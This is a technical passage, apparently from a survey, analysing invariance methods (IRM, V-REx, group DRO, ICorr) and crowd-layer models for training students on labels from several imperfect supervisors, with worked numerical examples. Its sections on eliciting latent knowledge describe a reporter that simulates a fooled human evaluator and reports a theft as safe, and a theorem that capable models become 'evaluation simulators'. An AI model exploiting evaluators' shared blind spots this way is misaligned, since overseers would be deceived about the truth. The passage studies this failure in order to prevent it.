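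The comparison requires a record of who gave which label. If we shuffled the labels into ten random piles, each pile would average 0.4T + 0.48C, and the cue would look as stable as the truth. *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020) describes a similar case with questions about pictures. One group of annotators might mostly pick pictures for which the answer to "What sport...?" is tennis, and another might prefer football. Treating the groups as environments exposes the shortcut from question to answer. Random partitions brought no benefit in the paper's experiments, so the gain depends on the information in the grouping.

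The example also assumes that length is unrelated to correctness, which is often false. Suppose long answers are right 60% of the time and short ones 40%. The nine judges are then 76% accurate and the tenth 64%. IRMv1 and V-REx with strong penalties predict 0.4T − 0.08C, as does group DRO, and this is still right on every answer. But the true feature no longer passes IRM's exact test, because the nine now give right answers a higher average label than the tenth does.

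### Supervisors of unequal accuracy

Even a truthful predictor can fail IRM's exact test when supervisors differ in accuracy. Take two judges, A and B, whose error rates are 0.1 and 0.3. A student minimizes log loss (cross-entropy) by predicting the right probabilities. The best prediction of A's labels gives the true answer a probability of 90%, or log-odds of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, while the best prediction of B's labels gives it 70%, or log-odds of 0.85. ERM on equal amounts of data from both settles on 80%, or 1.39. At that point, more confidence would reduce the loss on A's labels and less would reduce it on B's, so no single classifier on the true feature is optimal for both. The same is true under squared loss, where the best weight on T is 0.8 for A's labels and 0.4 for B's.

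This by itself does little harm. Log-odds of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.01 all give the same answer, so a student can lose confidence and still be right every time. The danger is that a cue may let the student even out the risks. Suppose supervisor A gives the true label with probability 0.8 and otherwise guesses. Supervisor B gives the true label with probability 0.4, goes by length with probability 0.45 and goes against length with probability 0.15. Their average labels are 0.8T and 0.4T + 0.3C.

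ERM predicts 0.6T + 0.15C and is right on every answer. Under very strong penalties, IRMv1 and V-REx both predict about 0.29T + 0.38C and are right on only half. A student that relies on the truth fits A's labels better than B's. Relying on length as well can close that gap, because it improves the fit only to B's labels. V-REx fails this way once β exceeds 37.5. Group DRO fits B, the noisier judge, and predicts 0.4T + 0.3C, which is also right on every answer.

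With two judges, we can predict when a strong penalty will backfire by comparing how much they differ in skill and in reliance on the cue. Skill, as before, is twice a judge's accuracy minus one. Reliance is how often the judge follows the cue minus how often the judge goes against it. When the cue is unrelated to the truth, the size of the cue's weight relative to the truth's is the difference in skill divided by the difference in reliance, here 0.4/0.3. So strict invariance helps when the judges differ more in reliance than in skill.

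When three or more judges differ in both respects, usually only a prediction of zero gives them all equal risks. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that V-REx can make predictions on clean data as poor as those on noisy data, and the zero prediction is an extreme form of this weakness.

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, found a similar collapse when the noise was in the inputs and differed between environments. In an example with one stable and one spurious feature, IRMv1 and V-REx both returned zero under the strongest penalties. Their method, ICorr, penalizes differences between environments in the covariance of prediction and label, because independent noise in the inputs does not change that covariance. They tested it on Colored MNIST with noise added to one training environment.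 On clean test images, ICorr averaged 53.7% accuracy, V-REx 43.2% and IRMv1 36.9%.

This remedy does not extend to judges who label the same items. Label errors shrink the covariance, and more so for careless judges. With squared loss and equal numbers of +1 and −1 labels from each judge, ICorr's penalty equals V-REx's up to a constant factor.

### Separate noise parameters for each supervisor

A more direct fix is to model each supervisor's mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the crowd layer, in which a shared network outputs probabilities for the true answer and a separate confusion matrix for each supervisor converts them into probabilities for that supervisor's labels. The network and the matrices are trained together. If the network is certain of the right answer, the matrices for A and B convert this to 90% and 70%, which give the two log-odds values. The network's output can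 then be the same for every supervisor even though their accuracies differ. The model uses the supervisor's identity only to choose the few numbers in the final matrix, so it has less room to learn a separate simulator for each supervisor.

Under squared loss, the counterpart of the confusion matrix is a separate multiplier for each judge, applied to a shared prediction. This works for A and B, where the best shared prediction gives the cue only 0.16 times as much weight as the truth. It fails with the ten judges. If the shared prediction is the truth, every multiplier is 0.4 and the average risk is 0.84. If it is the cue, the multipliers are 0.6 for the nine and −0.6 for the tenth, and the average risk falls to 0.64. Training therefore favors a solution that treats length as the truth and the tenth judge as usually wrong. Ruling out negative multipliers doesn't help, because the tenth judge's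 multiplier becomes zero and the average risk is 0.68, still below 0.84.

So the repair discards the disagreement between judges that solved the example. When all judges share one set of parameters, the tenth judge's labels are evidence against the cue, but with separate parameters the model can fit those labels as a bad judge's errors.

Ibrahim and colleagues note more generally that the crowd layer's solution is often not unique, because one can change the network's output and make the matrices undo the change. The solution becomes unique if, for every possible answer, some supervisor recognizes that answer almost perfectly and some items have it beyond doubt. This result assumes that a supervisor's errors depend only on the true answer. The nine judges violate that assumption, since each is right on every answer whose length matches the truth and on only 40% of the others. Letting the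 matrices vary with the input would describe these judges correctly, but Ibrahim and colleagues call it "fundamentally challenging" to separate the truth from the supervisors' errors in such a model.

A compromise is to measure each supervisor's accuracy on some gold labels, use it to set the noise parameters, and then require invariance. If we divide A's labels by A's skill of 0.8 and B's by 0.4, the averages become T and T + 0.75C. The truth now has the same weight for both judges and the cue does not, so IRMv1 recovers T exactly. V-REx also needs a correction, because the division makes B's labels much noisier. One option is to subtract a baseline from each risk, as Arjovsky and colleagues describe for worst-case training. A hundred gold labels would measure B's accuracy with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, which is usually precise enough in this example. Agreement between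 supervisors can't replace gold labels here, because ratings based on agreement were 86% for the nine biased judges and 36% for the tenth.

Li and Cai study how many gold labels it takes to choose the best weighting of several supervisors for a linear student. The number depends on how many independent differences between the candidate students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. There are always fewer of these differences than supervisors. A hundred gold labels would also show that the ERM student in the ten-judge example is right about half the time and that the truthful predictor is right every time. Someone with those labels could identify the better student without an invariance penalty, though they may still need the penalty to train it.

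## Errors that all supervisors share

Suppose the tenth judge in the earlier example also favours long answers, as strongly as the other nine. Every judge's average label is then 0.4T + 0.6C, where T is the truth and C is the length cue. A student that predicts this average has a risk of 0.48 on each judge's labels, the lowest possible. Its risks have zero variance and its IRMv1 slope is zero for all ten judges, so ERM, IRM, group DRO and V-REx all return this student, however strong the penalty. The student is right on only half of the answers because it gives the cue more weight than the truth. A student that predicts 0.4T, using only the truth, is equally invariant but has a risk of 0.84 for every judge.

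### Why copying a shared error lowers every risk

This happens whenever all the supervisors make the same mistake. Let S be the set of inputs on which they all give the same wrong label, and let P(S) be the share of inputs that belong to S. Take any student f that answers correctly on S. Now build a second student, g, that gives the supervisors' wrong label on S and agrees with f everywhere else. If risk is the share of labels that a student fails to match, then for every supervisor e:

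Rₑ(g) = Rₑ(f) − P(S)

The students f and g make the same predictions except on S, where f matches none of the supervisors' labels and g matches all of them. Replacing f with g therefore lowers both the average risk and the largest risk by P(S) and leaves the variance of the risks unchanged. The MM-REx objective also falls by P(S), whatever the minimum weight, because its weights add up to 1. Under squared error and cross-entropy too, any change in the student's predictions on S changes all the risks by the same amount, because the supervisors' labels are identical there.

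IRMv1 does no better, because items on which the supervisors agree do not affect the difference between their slopes. If the slopes are equal for f, they are also equal for g, and rescaling the predictions brings them all to zero.

Suppose three supervisors, A, B and C, err together on 10% of inputs and each errs alone on a further 5%.

| Student | Risk on A | Risk on B | Risk on C | Variance | Correct answers |
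|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful predictor | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 100% |
| Copies only the shared error | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 90% |
| Copies all of A's labels | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0022 | 85% |

When β is above 112.5, the V-REx objective is lower for the truthful predictor than for the copy of A, but at every β it is lower still for the student that copies only the shared error. Training across supervisors thus removes the private errors and keeps the shared one, as a majority vote would here. The resulting student is 90% accurate, which closes 5 of the 15 points between its supervisors' 85% and perfect accuracy. A positive score for performance gap recovered therefore does not show that the shared errors have gone.

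Knowing the supervisors' accuracy would not solve the problem. We would then know that the truthful predictor has a risk of exactly 0.15 on each supervisor's labels, but a student that copies the shared error and also makes mistakes on another 10% of inputs, where all three supervisors are right, has the same three risks.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano and colleagues studied this problem with a single human supervisor. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Its reporter uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People watch the videos and label the reporter's training examples.

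The reporter could learn to be a "direct translator", which reports what the predictor's internal state implies, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor has to represent the trick to forecast the video correctly, so the direct translator reports the theft. The human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If the person labelling this example is fooled by the picture, the simulator has a lower loss on it than the direct translator.

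For most of their report, Christiano and colleagues assume that the labels contain no errors. The two reporters then have the same loss, so training could still produce the wrong one. In an appendix on imperfect labels, they concede that the simulator can exploit any systematic error. They hope to find a training method that favours the translator when the labels are perfect, since this would leave some margin for error. For instance, if 10,000 examples were enough to train the reporter, the method should tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000.

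Their research method is a game in which one player proposes a training strategy and the other looks for any possible world where it fails. A single counterexample is enough to reject a strategy, so the counterexamples below show that a proposal isn't guaranteed to work, though it might still work in practice.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest held in early 2022, describe a group of proposals that train the reporter on a sequence of overseers, H(1) to H(N), each more careful or better informed than the last. This resembles training across supervisors, but it also uses their order, in the hope that the reporter will extrapolate from the improvements to the truth. It fails if the reporter instead learns to simulate a later overseer, H(M), who is better than anyone in the training data but still misses some kinds of tampering. Attaching each overseer's number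 to the labels prevents the reporter from always simulating H(M), because it must then reproduce the mistakes of every earlier overseer. But the reporter may learn only how labels depend on the number, and its answers for a number outside the training range need not be true.

Other contestants proposed training many reporters on different data, or from different random starting points, and selecting those that agree with the rest. The Alignment Research Center objects that this can help only if some of them are already direct translators. If training favours a particular human simulator, many of the reporters will be copies of it, and the agreement test will select them.

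One prize-winning idea varies the predictor instead of the people. It trains a series of predictors, from simple to powerful, each with its own reporter, and keeps the change from one reporter to the next as simple as possible. Direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions when the predictor is simple, and small updates might then preserve it. This can fail if a later predictor adds a completely new way of modelling the world, because the translator would need a large new component to interpret it, and simulating a human may be simpler.

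Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator depends on where one particular predictor stores each fact, so it produces nonsense when we attach it to another. A human simulator needs only the predicted video, which it can get from any of them. Invariance across predictors is therefore a sign of the wrong reporter here. (The counterexample is a simulator that checks which predictor it is attached to and deliberately produces nonsense if it is not the usual one.)

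### A proof with causal influence diagrams

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) turns the informal argument into theorems. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows from causes to effects and different kinds of node for facts, decisions and rewards. In one example, a model judges whether a piece of code is correct, and an engineer evaluates its answers. The reward is 1 if the model's answer matches the engineer's best guess and 0 otherwise. When a bug is too subtle for the engineer to find, the reward depends only on what the engineer can observe, and no arrow runs directly to the reward from whether the code is correct.

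A model is called robustly capable if it earns the highest expected reward under every change in the distribution of its environment. According to one theorem, if an evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can predict, every robustly capable model is an "evaluation simulator" that gives the answers the evaluator believes. If the mistakes are unpredictable noise, honest answers may still earn the most reward.

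The evaluator can be any mechanism that produces the reward, so the theorem should also apply to a panel that decides by majority vote. The other members usually outvote a member that makes a mistake alone, but the panel's verdict includes every mistake that all the members share. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, since a model that always maximizes agreement with the evaluator must agree with it even when it is wrong.

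The second theorem applies even when the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. A training method that has no preference among robustly capable models may still produce the simulator, because the simulator and an honest model both earn full reward during training. Removing every shared error from the training labels therefore does not guarantee an honest model. Friedl and colleagues do not show that the simulator is the likely outcome, and their theorem does not cover methods that favour honest models or inspect a model's internal workings. They also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

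### What disagreement leaves unknown

Li and Cai calculate how much of the supervisors' error reaches a student that learns linearly from their labels. Supervisor j provides the labels f + eⱼ, where f is the unknown true function and the error eⱼ can be any function of the input. They mix the supervisors' labels with weights wⱼ that add up to 1, which gives f + e, where e = Σⱼ wⱼeⱼ. They use the same learner for every mixture, for example a final layer fit by least squares on fixed features. Because the learner is linear, training on a mixture of labels gives the same result as mixing the students trained on each supervisor alone.

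Unlike the risks above, which compare the student with the supervisors' labels, Li and Cai's risk compares it with the truth. For a least-squares student:

mean squared error = A + ‖Pe‖²

Here A is the error of a student trained on gold labels, Pe is the part of the mixed error that the student can represent, and ‖·‖² is the mean square over inputs. Training removes the rest of the supervisors' error. For other linear learners, such as ridge regression, the formula becomes ‖Te − b‖², where T maps training labels to the student's predictions and b = f − Tf is what the student misses when it trains on gold labels. Label errors can then offset the learner's bias. For example, if the true value is always 1 and the student learns to predict half the label value, training on labels of 2 gives zero error, while training on gold labels gives an error of 0.25.

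We can use the least-squares formula to calculate how much adding supervisors would help. Suppose each supervisor's error is the sum of a shared part s and a private part, and that all these parts are uncorrelated with one another once the student has learned them. Because the weights add up to 1, every mixture of supervisors contains all of s. If the shared part adds 0.2 to the student's squared error and each private part would add 0.5 on its own, a student of one supervisor has an error of A + 0.7. With ten equally weighted supervisors, the error falls to A + 0.25, and with a thousand it is still slightly above A + 0.2.

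Shared errors can also hide which weights are best. Li and Cai construct two worlds from three independent features, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can represent u and z but not v. One supervisor's labels are 2u + z + v and the other's are −2u + z − v. The truth is ½u + v in one world and −½u − v in the other. The inputs, the supervisors' labels and the students trained on them are the same in both worlds, so we can't tell the worlds apart without gold labels. The table gives the student's squared error against the truth.

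| Training labels | Error if the truth is ½u + v | Error if the truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 5/8 and 3/8 | 2 | 3 |
| Equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Weights of 3/8 and 5/8 | 3 | 2 |
| Gold labels | 1 | 1 |

Each world has its own best weights, and using them in the other world adds 1 to the error. Equal weights keep the expected error within 0.25 of the best in either world, and no method of choosing weights without gold labels can guarantee a smaller gap. We also cannot tell whether training helps, because a student trained only on the first supervisor has a squared error 1 higher than that supervisor's in the first world and 3 lower in the second.

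The two supervisors' labels differ by 4u + 2v in both worlds, and so do their errors. The average of their errors is z − ½u − v in one world and z + ½u + v in the other, so it cannot be determined from their disagreement. Both supervisors' labels also include z, which is not part of the truth in either world. This adds 1 to the student's error whatever the weights.

Extra knowledge about the supervisors can narrow the gap. If we know exactly how each supervisor learned, for example by least squares on gold labels using its own known features, then their labels determine the truth except for the part that none of their features can express, which is their common blind spot. Li and Cai also consider an assumption similar to the Dawid-Skene model's, that each supervisor's error is uncorrelated with the students trained on the others. With at least three supervisors, this assumption leaves only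 one unknown number in the choice of weights, but shared errors generally violate it.

Gold labels can settle the choice of weights. With n of them, the expected excess error is at most v₀²d/n, where v₀² is an upper bound on the mean square of the gold labels after subtracting anything already known about the truth, and d measures the unresolved differences between the candidate students. Li and Cai prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In simulations with d equal to 2, 4 and 8, the excess error times n, in units of the label noise, was 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65. In the two-worlds example, the candidate students differ only in their coefficient on u, so d is 1. Estimating that coefficient from 100 noiseless gold labels gives an expected excess error of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for equal weights.

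But the best weights still leave an error of 2, and a student trained on gold labels has an error of 1, because every mixture contains z. Shared errors therefore limit how long the weak supervisors remain useful as gold labels accumulate. Li and Cai estimate that, in Gaussian examples, their advantage over gold labels alone ends near

n ≈ σ²(D − d)/R

where σ² is the noise in the gold labels, D is the effective number of dimensions in which the truth can vary, and R is how far the best mixture's error exceeds A. With σ² = 1, D = 1,000 and three supervisors, this is about 10,000 gold labels if R is 0.1 and about 2,000 if R is 0.5.

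All the experiments use synthetic data. The formulas cover squared error and linear students, so they apply to fine-tuning a whole neural network only where a linear approximation is accurate.

### When a student can escape a shared error

A student cannot learn a supervisor's error that it cannot represent. Li and Cai compare two cases in which the supervisors' mean squared error is 5 and a student trained on gold labels has an error of 2. When most of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent, a student trained on their labels has an error of 3, so it outperforms them. When most of the error lies within what the student can represent, that student's error is 6.

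This protection requires a student that can represent all or most of the truth but not the mistake. That is plausible for a small final layer on fixed features, but less so for a large model when we fine-tune all of its weights. Any language model can easily represent a bias towards long answers, for example. The protection also weakens as students become more capable. In the formula, richer features reduce A but cause the student to learn more of the supervisors' error, and a least-squares student that can represent every function reproduces its labels exactly.

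Training might instead favour truthful answers for reasons unrelated to the labels. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing complexity, because a human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, whereas a direct translator only has to locate each concept in the predictor. Their counterexample is a very large predictor, for which the translator may be more complex than the simulator, because the translator may grow with the predictor and the simulator need not. In practice, the predictor may also contain a model of human reasoning that the simulator can reuse. They were more hopeful about penalizing computation time, because the translator can reuse the predictor's calculations.

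Enough labels can outweigh any fixed preference of this kind. Suppose the truthful predictor takes a million fewer bits to describe than the simulator, and training chooses the student that gives the shortest total description of itself and the labels. In the example with three supervisors and a 10% shared error, the simulator saves about 0.32 bits per label, so training chooses it after roughly three million labels. If the shared error affected one input in 10,000, the simulator would need about 2.4 billion labels. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same wrong label far more often than one input in 10,000. Christiano and colleagues suggest finding the examples that tip training towards the simulator and checking or discarding them, but this works only if there are few.

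Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, analyse a student whose pretraining strongly favours correct answers. They treat its output as a mixture over hidden concepts and assume that it answers well once it has the right concept, so the weak labels only have to indicate which concept that is. Two common methods still fail to converge on the correct answers, even with unlimited data. A student fine-tuned on the weak labels learns some of their bias. Label refinement, which puts weakly labelled examples into the pretrained model's prompt and has it write new labels, leaves some weight on the wrong concepts. They prove that a third procedure, which uses the pretraining distribution as well as the weak labels, does converge. However, it assumes that the mathematical form of each concept's distribution is known, and they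 caution that it may be impractical. Shared errors add a further difficulty because "what these supervisors would say" may itself be one of the student's concepts, and the weak labels would match that concept better than they match the truth.

The remaining option is to add a supervisor who does not share the error. Suppose the three supervisors in the first table are joined by a fourth, D, who is right on the 10% of inputs that the others all get wrong but errs on a different 15%. The truthful predictor then has a risk of 0.15 for all four supervisors. The student that copies the shared error has a risk of 0.05 for A, B and C and 0.25 for D. Between these two students, ERM still selects the one that copies the error, because its average risk is 0.10 rather than 0.15. Group DRO selects the truthful predictor, as does V-REx once β exceeds about 27.

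A new supervisor can help even if it has some of the shared error. Li and Cai give an exact condition for when adding a supervisor improves the best mixture with non-negative weights. If averaging has removed the private errors and left only the shared error, a new supervisor helps when it has a weaker version of that error and its other errors, however large, are uncorrelated with the shared error. Its best weight may be very small, though, and finding that weight requires gold labels.

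Christiano and colleagues propose such a supervisor for the vault. One person operates the vault's controls, tries to tamper with the camera in a way that other people will miss, and then labels the resulting video. The operator planned the tampering and so knows what happened, which means that a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer gets these examples wrong. Their counterexample is a reporter that simulates an exceptionally thorough viewer, who checks for every trick that a person could have planned. This reporter gets all of the operator's examples right, but it still misses tampering that relies on physics no human understands. No person could label such a case correctly, so adding people to the panel would not expose the error.

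## Theorems and small experiments in which IRM fails

Even when supervisors make different errors, IRM can keep a spurious cue or discard the true signal along with it. Researchers found this soon after the method appeared, mostly by closely analyzing the small experiment that had made it look promising.

### Colored MNIST

That experiment is Colored MNIST, in which a digit's colour predicts its label better than its shape does in training but is usually wrong in the test. Arjovsky and colleagues put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and coloured each digit red or green according to the resulting label.

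IRM's accuracy was 50 points higher than ERM's in the test environment but 17 points lower in training, at 70.8% compared with 87.4%. A network given only grayscale images reached 73.0% in the test environment, six points higher than IRM.

The result depended on when the penalty was applied and how strongly. The released code trains for about 500 steps, with almost no penalty for the first 190, then abruptly raises the penalty weight to the order of 100,000. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the experiment, came close to the published accuracy, but its results varied a good deal with the random seed. When the penalty was too heavy, the network gave every image the same output and stayed at 50% accuracy. A network that always outputs zero avoids the penalty, because the penalty measures how the loss changes when the output is rescaled, and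 rescaling zero changes nothing.

IRM's reported success also depended on using the test environment to choose settings. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. They did not do this for ERM. Kamath and colleagues reran both methods with 100 random settings each, using squared error, and IRM still had a much lower test loss than ERM. But when they picked the run that best met IRM's training objective, its test loss was higher than that of always predicting zero.

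### More biases than supervisors

Colored MNIST has two environments and one spurious cue. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a model with more cues. The label y is +1 or −1. The stable features are Gaussian with mean yμ, where μ is the same in every environment. The d spurious features are Gaussian with mean yμₑ, where μₑ changes between environments. The student sees a mixture of both kinds of features and has unlimited data.

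If the mixture is linear, the number of environments E exceeds d, and the environments are not degenerate, every useful linear solution that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features. If E is instead d or less and the means μₑ are linearly independent, some solution that uses spurious features also satisfies the constraint. This solution has a lower risk than the best stable predictor, so IRM's objective favors it.

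The proof relies on finding a weighted sum of the spurious features whose best coefficient is the same in every environment. Each environment imposes one linear equation on the d weights, so a solution exists as long as there are no more equations than weights.

The same counting applies to supervisors. Suppose two judges label the same answers. Length, C₁, and a confident tone, C₂, are each +1 or −1, independent of each other and of the truth T. The judges' average labels are:

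A: 0.4T + 0.4C₁ + 0.2C₂

B: 0.4T + 0.2C₁ + 0.4C₂

Both judges are right 70% of the time. They weight each cue differently, but the sum of the two cues predicts A's labels exactly as well as B's. ERM returns the student 0.4T + 0.3C₁ + 0.3C₂, which has a squared error of 0.66 and an IRMv1 slope of zero on each judge's labels. IRM, group DRO and V-REx therefore return the same student as ERM, and it is wrong on the quarter of answers where both cues are wrong.

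A student that ignores the truth and predicts 0.3C₁ + 0.3C₂ is just as invariant as one that uses only the truth, and it has a lower error on both judges' labels (0.82 versus 0.84). Similarly, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that in their model, with too few environments, a predictor built entirely from spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint and make fewer mistakes than the stable predictor wherever the spurious signal is strong enough.

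A third judge with an average label of 0.4T + 0.1C₁ + 0.1C₂ would expose both cues, and IRM would then return 0.4T. If the third judge instead gave both cues a weight of 0.3, it would expose neither, because the sum of the cues would predict all three judges' labels equally well. Removing d independent biases therefore takes at least d + 1 supervisors who differ in the right ways, so Kohli's nine language models could expose at most eight. Text contains far more than eight potential cues, although only those that influence the supervisors' labels matter.

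This is a worst-case requirement, and it is weaker than the one in the earlier theory. The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires roughly n − r + n/r environments, where n is the number of observed inputs and r is the rank of the learned representation. With 1,000 inputs and a rank of 10, that is 1,090 environments. If the inputs contain ten spurious features, the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires 11. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues with ten stable and ten spurious inputs, three environments were enough for IRM to estimate the weights more accurately than ERM in all eight set-ups.

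### A small penalty can hide a bad predictor

The nonlinear result is more worrying, because adding environments helps only if they cover nearly everything the student will encounter later. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around the typical spurious features of each training environment. They then construct a predictor that uses only the stable features when an input's spurious features fall inside one of these balls, and otherwise uses all the features, as ERM would.

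In high dimensions, almost all training examples fall inside the balls. With 100 spurious features and balls of a suitable size, fewer than four examples in a million fall outside. The IRM penalty shrinks with the square of the share outside, so it is practically zero. The ordinary loss is slightly lower than the stable predictor's because ERM does better on the few examples outside. If a new environment's spurious features are centred far enough from the training ones, almost all of its examples fall outside the balls. If those features are also strong enough and their relation to the label reverses, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to V-REx and similar penalties.

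The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that gradient descent finds it. In weak supervision, the predictor corresponds to a student that answers truthfully on the kinds of question the supervisors labelled but follows their biases on harder ones. Such a student is plausible, and no penalty computed on the labelled questions can rule it out.

### The two-bit example

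Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 can fail even with a single cue and unlimited data. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits. The stable bit X₁ differs from the label with probability α in every environment, and the cue X₂ differs from the label with probability βₑ in environment e. They lowered α from Colored MNIST's 0.25 to 0.1 and used training environments with βₑ at 0.2 and 0.25, so the stable bit predicts the label better than the cue does.

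Let u be the student's prediction when both bits are +1, and v its prediction when X₁ is +1 and X₂ is −1. For the opposite inputs the signs reverse. Under squared error, the IRMv1 slope in an environment is zero when

(0.9 − 0.8βₑ)u² + (0.1 + 0.8βₑ)v² = (0.9 − βₑ)u + (βₑ − 0.1)v

If this holds for two different values of βₑ, then either u = v or u + v = 1.25. The first case gives two solutions, the zero prediction and the stable predictor we want, u = v = 0.8. The second gives two more, both of which use the cue. One of them, u = 0.956 and v = 0.294, has the lowest training loss of the four, so IRMv1 with a very large penalty yields it. The cue's weight is 0.33 under IRMv1, compared with 0.25 under ERM.

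IRMv1 accepts this solution because it checks only whether scaling all the predictions would lower the loss. When the two bits agree, the average label is about 0.95 in one environment and 0.93 in the other, so the prediction of 0.956 is too confident. When they disagree, the averages are 0.38 and 0.50, so the prediction of 0.294 is not confident enough. These errors cancel in the slope of the loss with respect to the scale. The original IRM constraint would reject the solution because it compares average labels across environments separately for each value of the prediction.

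Adding environments does not remove the extra solutions, because a solution that satisfies the equation at two values of βₑ satisfies it at all of them. It could only change which solution has the lowest average loss, and only if the cue were much less reliable in the new environments. By the same algebra, the extra solutions exist only when α is below about 0.146. Colored MNIST was therefore too noisy to have them, at least under squared error.

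Jin and colleagues reproduced the example and added V-REx and their own method, ICorr. The table gives half the mean squared error under the strongest possible penalties. For the last column, the training inputs contained random noise that differed between environments.

| Student | Training, βₑ = 0.2 | Training, βₑ = 0.25 | Cue reversed, βₑ = 0.9 | Cue reversed, after noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
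| Stable bit only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| IRMv1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| V-REx | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| ICorr | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

So IRMv1 does worse than ERM when the cue reverses, but only in the confidence of its predictions. All the students trained without noise follow the sign of X₁ and are right 90% of the time in every environment. Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with these noise rates, where IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

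This trap does not arise when supervisors label the same items and the student uses one true feature and one cue. The mean square of the predictions is then the same for every supervisor, and the condition has only two solutions, one of which is zero. The other may still rely on the cue if the supervisors differ in accuracy.

### Unequal noise

A loss of 0.50 in the table means the student predicts zero for every input. Jin and colleagues produced this collapse by adding Gaussian noise to both bits, with a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01 in one environment and a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.02 in the other. IRMv1 collapsed only when λ exceeded about 41 million, far beyond the weight used for Colored MNIST. But once λ reached about 1,000, it relied on the cue even more than it had without the noise.

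Small differences in label quality have the same effect. Kamath and colleagues took three environments with α at 0.25, in which the strict IRMv1 constraint finds the stable predictor. They then shifted each error rate by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error, and only the zero prediction satisfied the constraint. A moderate λ tolerates such mismatches. However, supervisors' true accuracies may differ by ten or twenty percentage points, and more data will not shrink that difference.

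ICorr avoids the collapse in the table, but its proof assumes that label noise is the same in every environment. ICorr equalizes the covariance between prediction and label, and random label errors multiply that covariance by the supervisor's skill. Dividing by the standard deviations to get a true correlation does not remove this factor, because balanced yes-or-no labels have the same standard deviation whatever their accuracy.

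A strong ICorr penalty fails in the same way as V-REx on the earlier pair of judges, whose average labels are 0.8T and 0.4T + 0.3C, because the predictions of a student aT + bC have covariances of 0.8a and 0.4a + 0.3b with the two judges' labels.

ICorr becomes useful once we know each judge's skill from gold labels. Dividing the labels by 0.8 and 0.4 changes the covariances to a and a + 0.75b, which are equal only when b is zero. ICorr then needs no further correction, unlike V-REx.

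### Replies from IRM's defenders

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, argue that the comparison with ERM depends on what differs between environments. If only the mix of inputs changes and the expected label for each input stays the same, the two methods converge on the same answer and need similar amounts of data. If a cue is an effect of the label, or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM remains biased even with unlimited data. For linear and polynomial models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that an approximate form of IRM gets close to the right predictor with a finite sample. (They had to correct an error in one of the proofs, but the main findings stand.)

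The number of environments the guarantee requires grows like nᵖ for a polynomial of degree p in n inputs. A quadratic relationship over 20 inputs therefore needs about 400 environments, which is more distinct supervisors than anyone has.

Ahuja and colleagues tested the theory on four versions of Colored MNIST, with between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. IRM and ERM did about equally well when only the mix of inputs changed, and IRM did better on the other three. In the version most like weak supervision, the colour depends on whether the label was randomly flipped to the wrong value, much as a feature of a question might indicate that a supervisor will misjudge it. IRM's error rate on this version was 45%, compared with about 70% for ERM. The best possible rate is 25% and guessing gives 50%, so IRM did only slightly better than guessing and ERM did worse.

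In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) attribute part of IRM's failure to optimization. Most implementations had copied the original code and computed each step on all 50,000 training images, which makes it easier to get stuck in a poor solution. Using batches of 1,000 raised the average accuracy of seven IRM variants on Colored MNIST from 67.0% to 68.4%. It also nearly erased the differences between the variants, so some of those differences had apparently come from the batch size. Better optimization cannot help when the wrong student scores better on the objective, as in the two-bit example.

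Zhang and colleagues also object to testing in a single environment. A rule that reverses the training correlation between colour and label would score 90% in the usual Colored MNIST test, well above the 75% that a rule using only shape can reach, yet it would be no more invariant than ERM. They instead average results over several test environments with different colour correlations.

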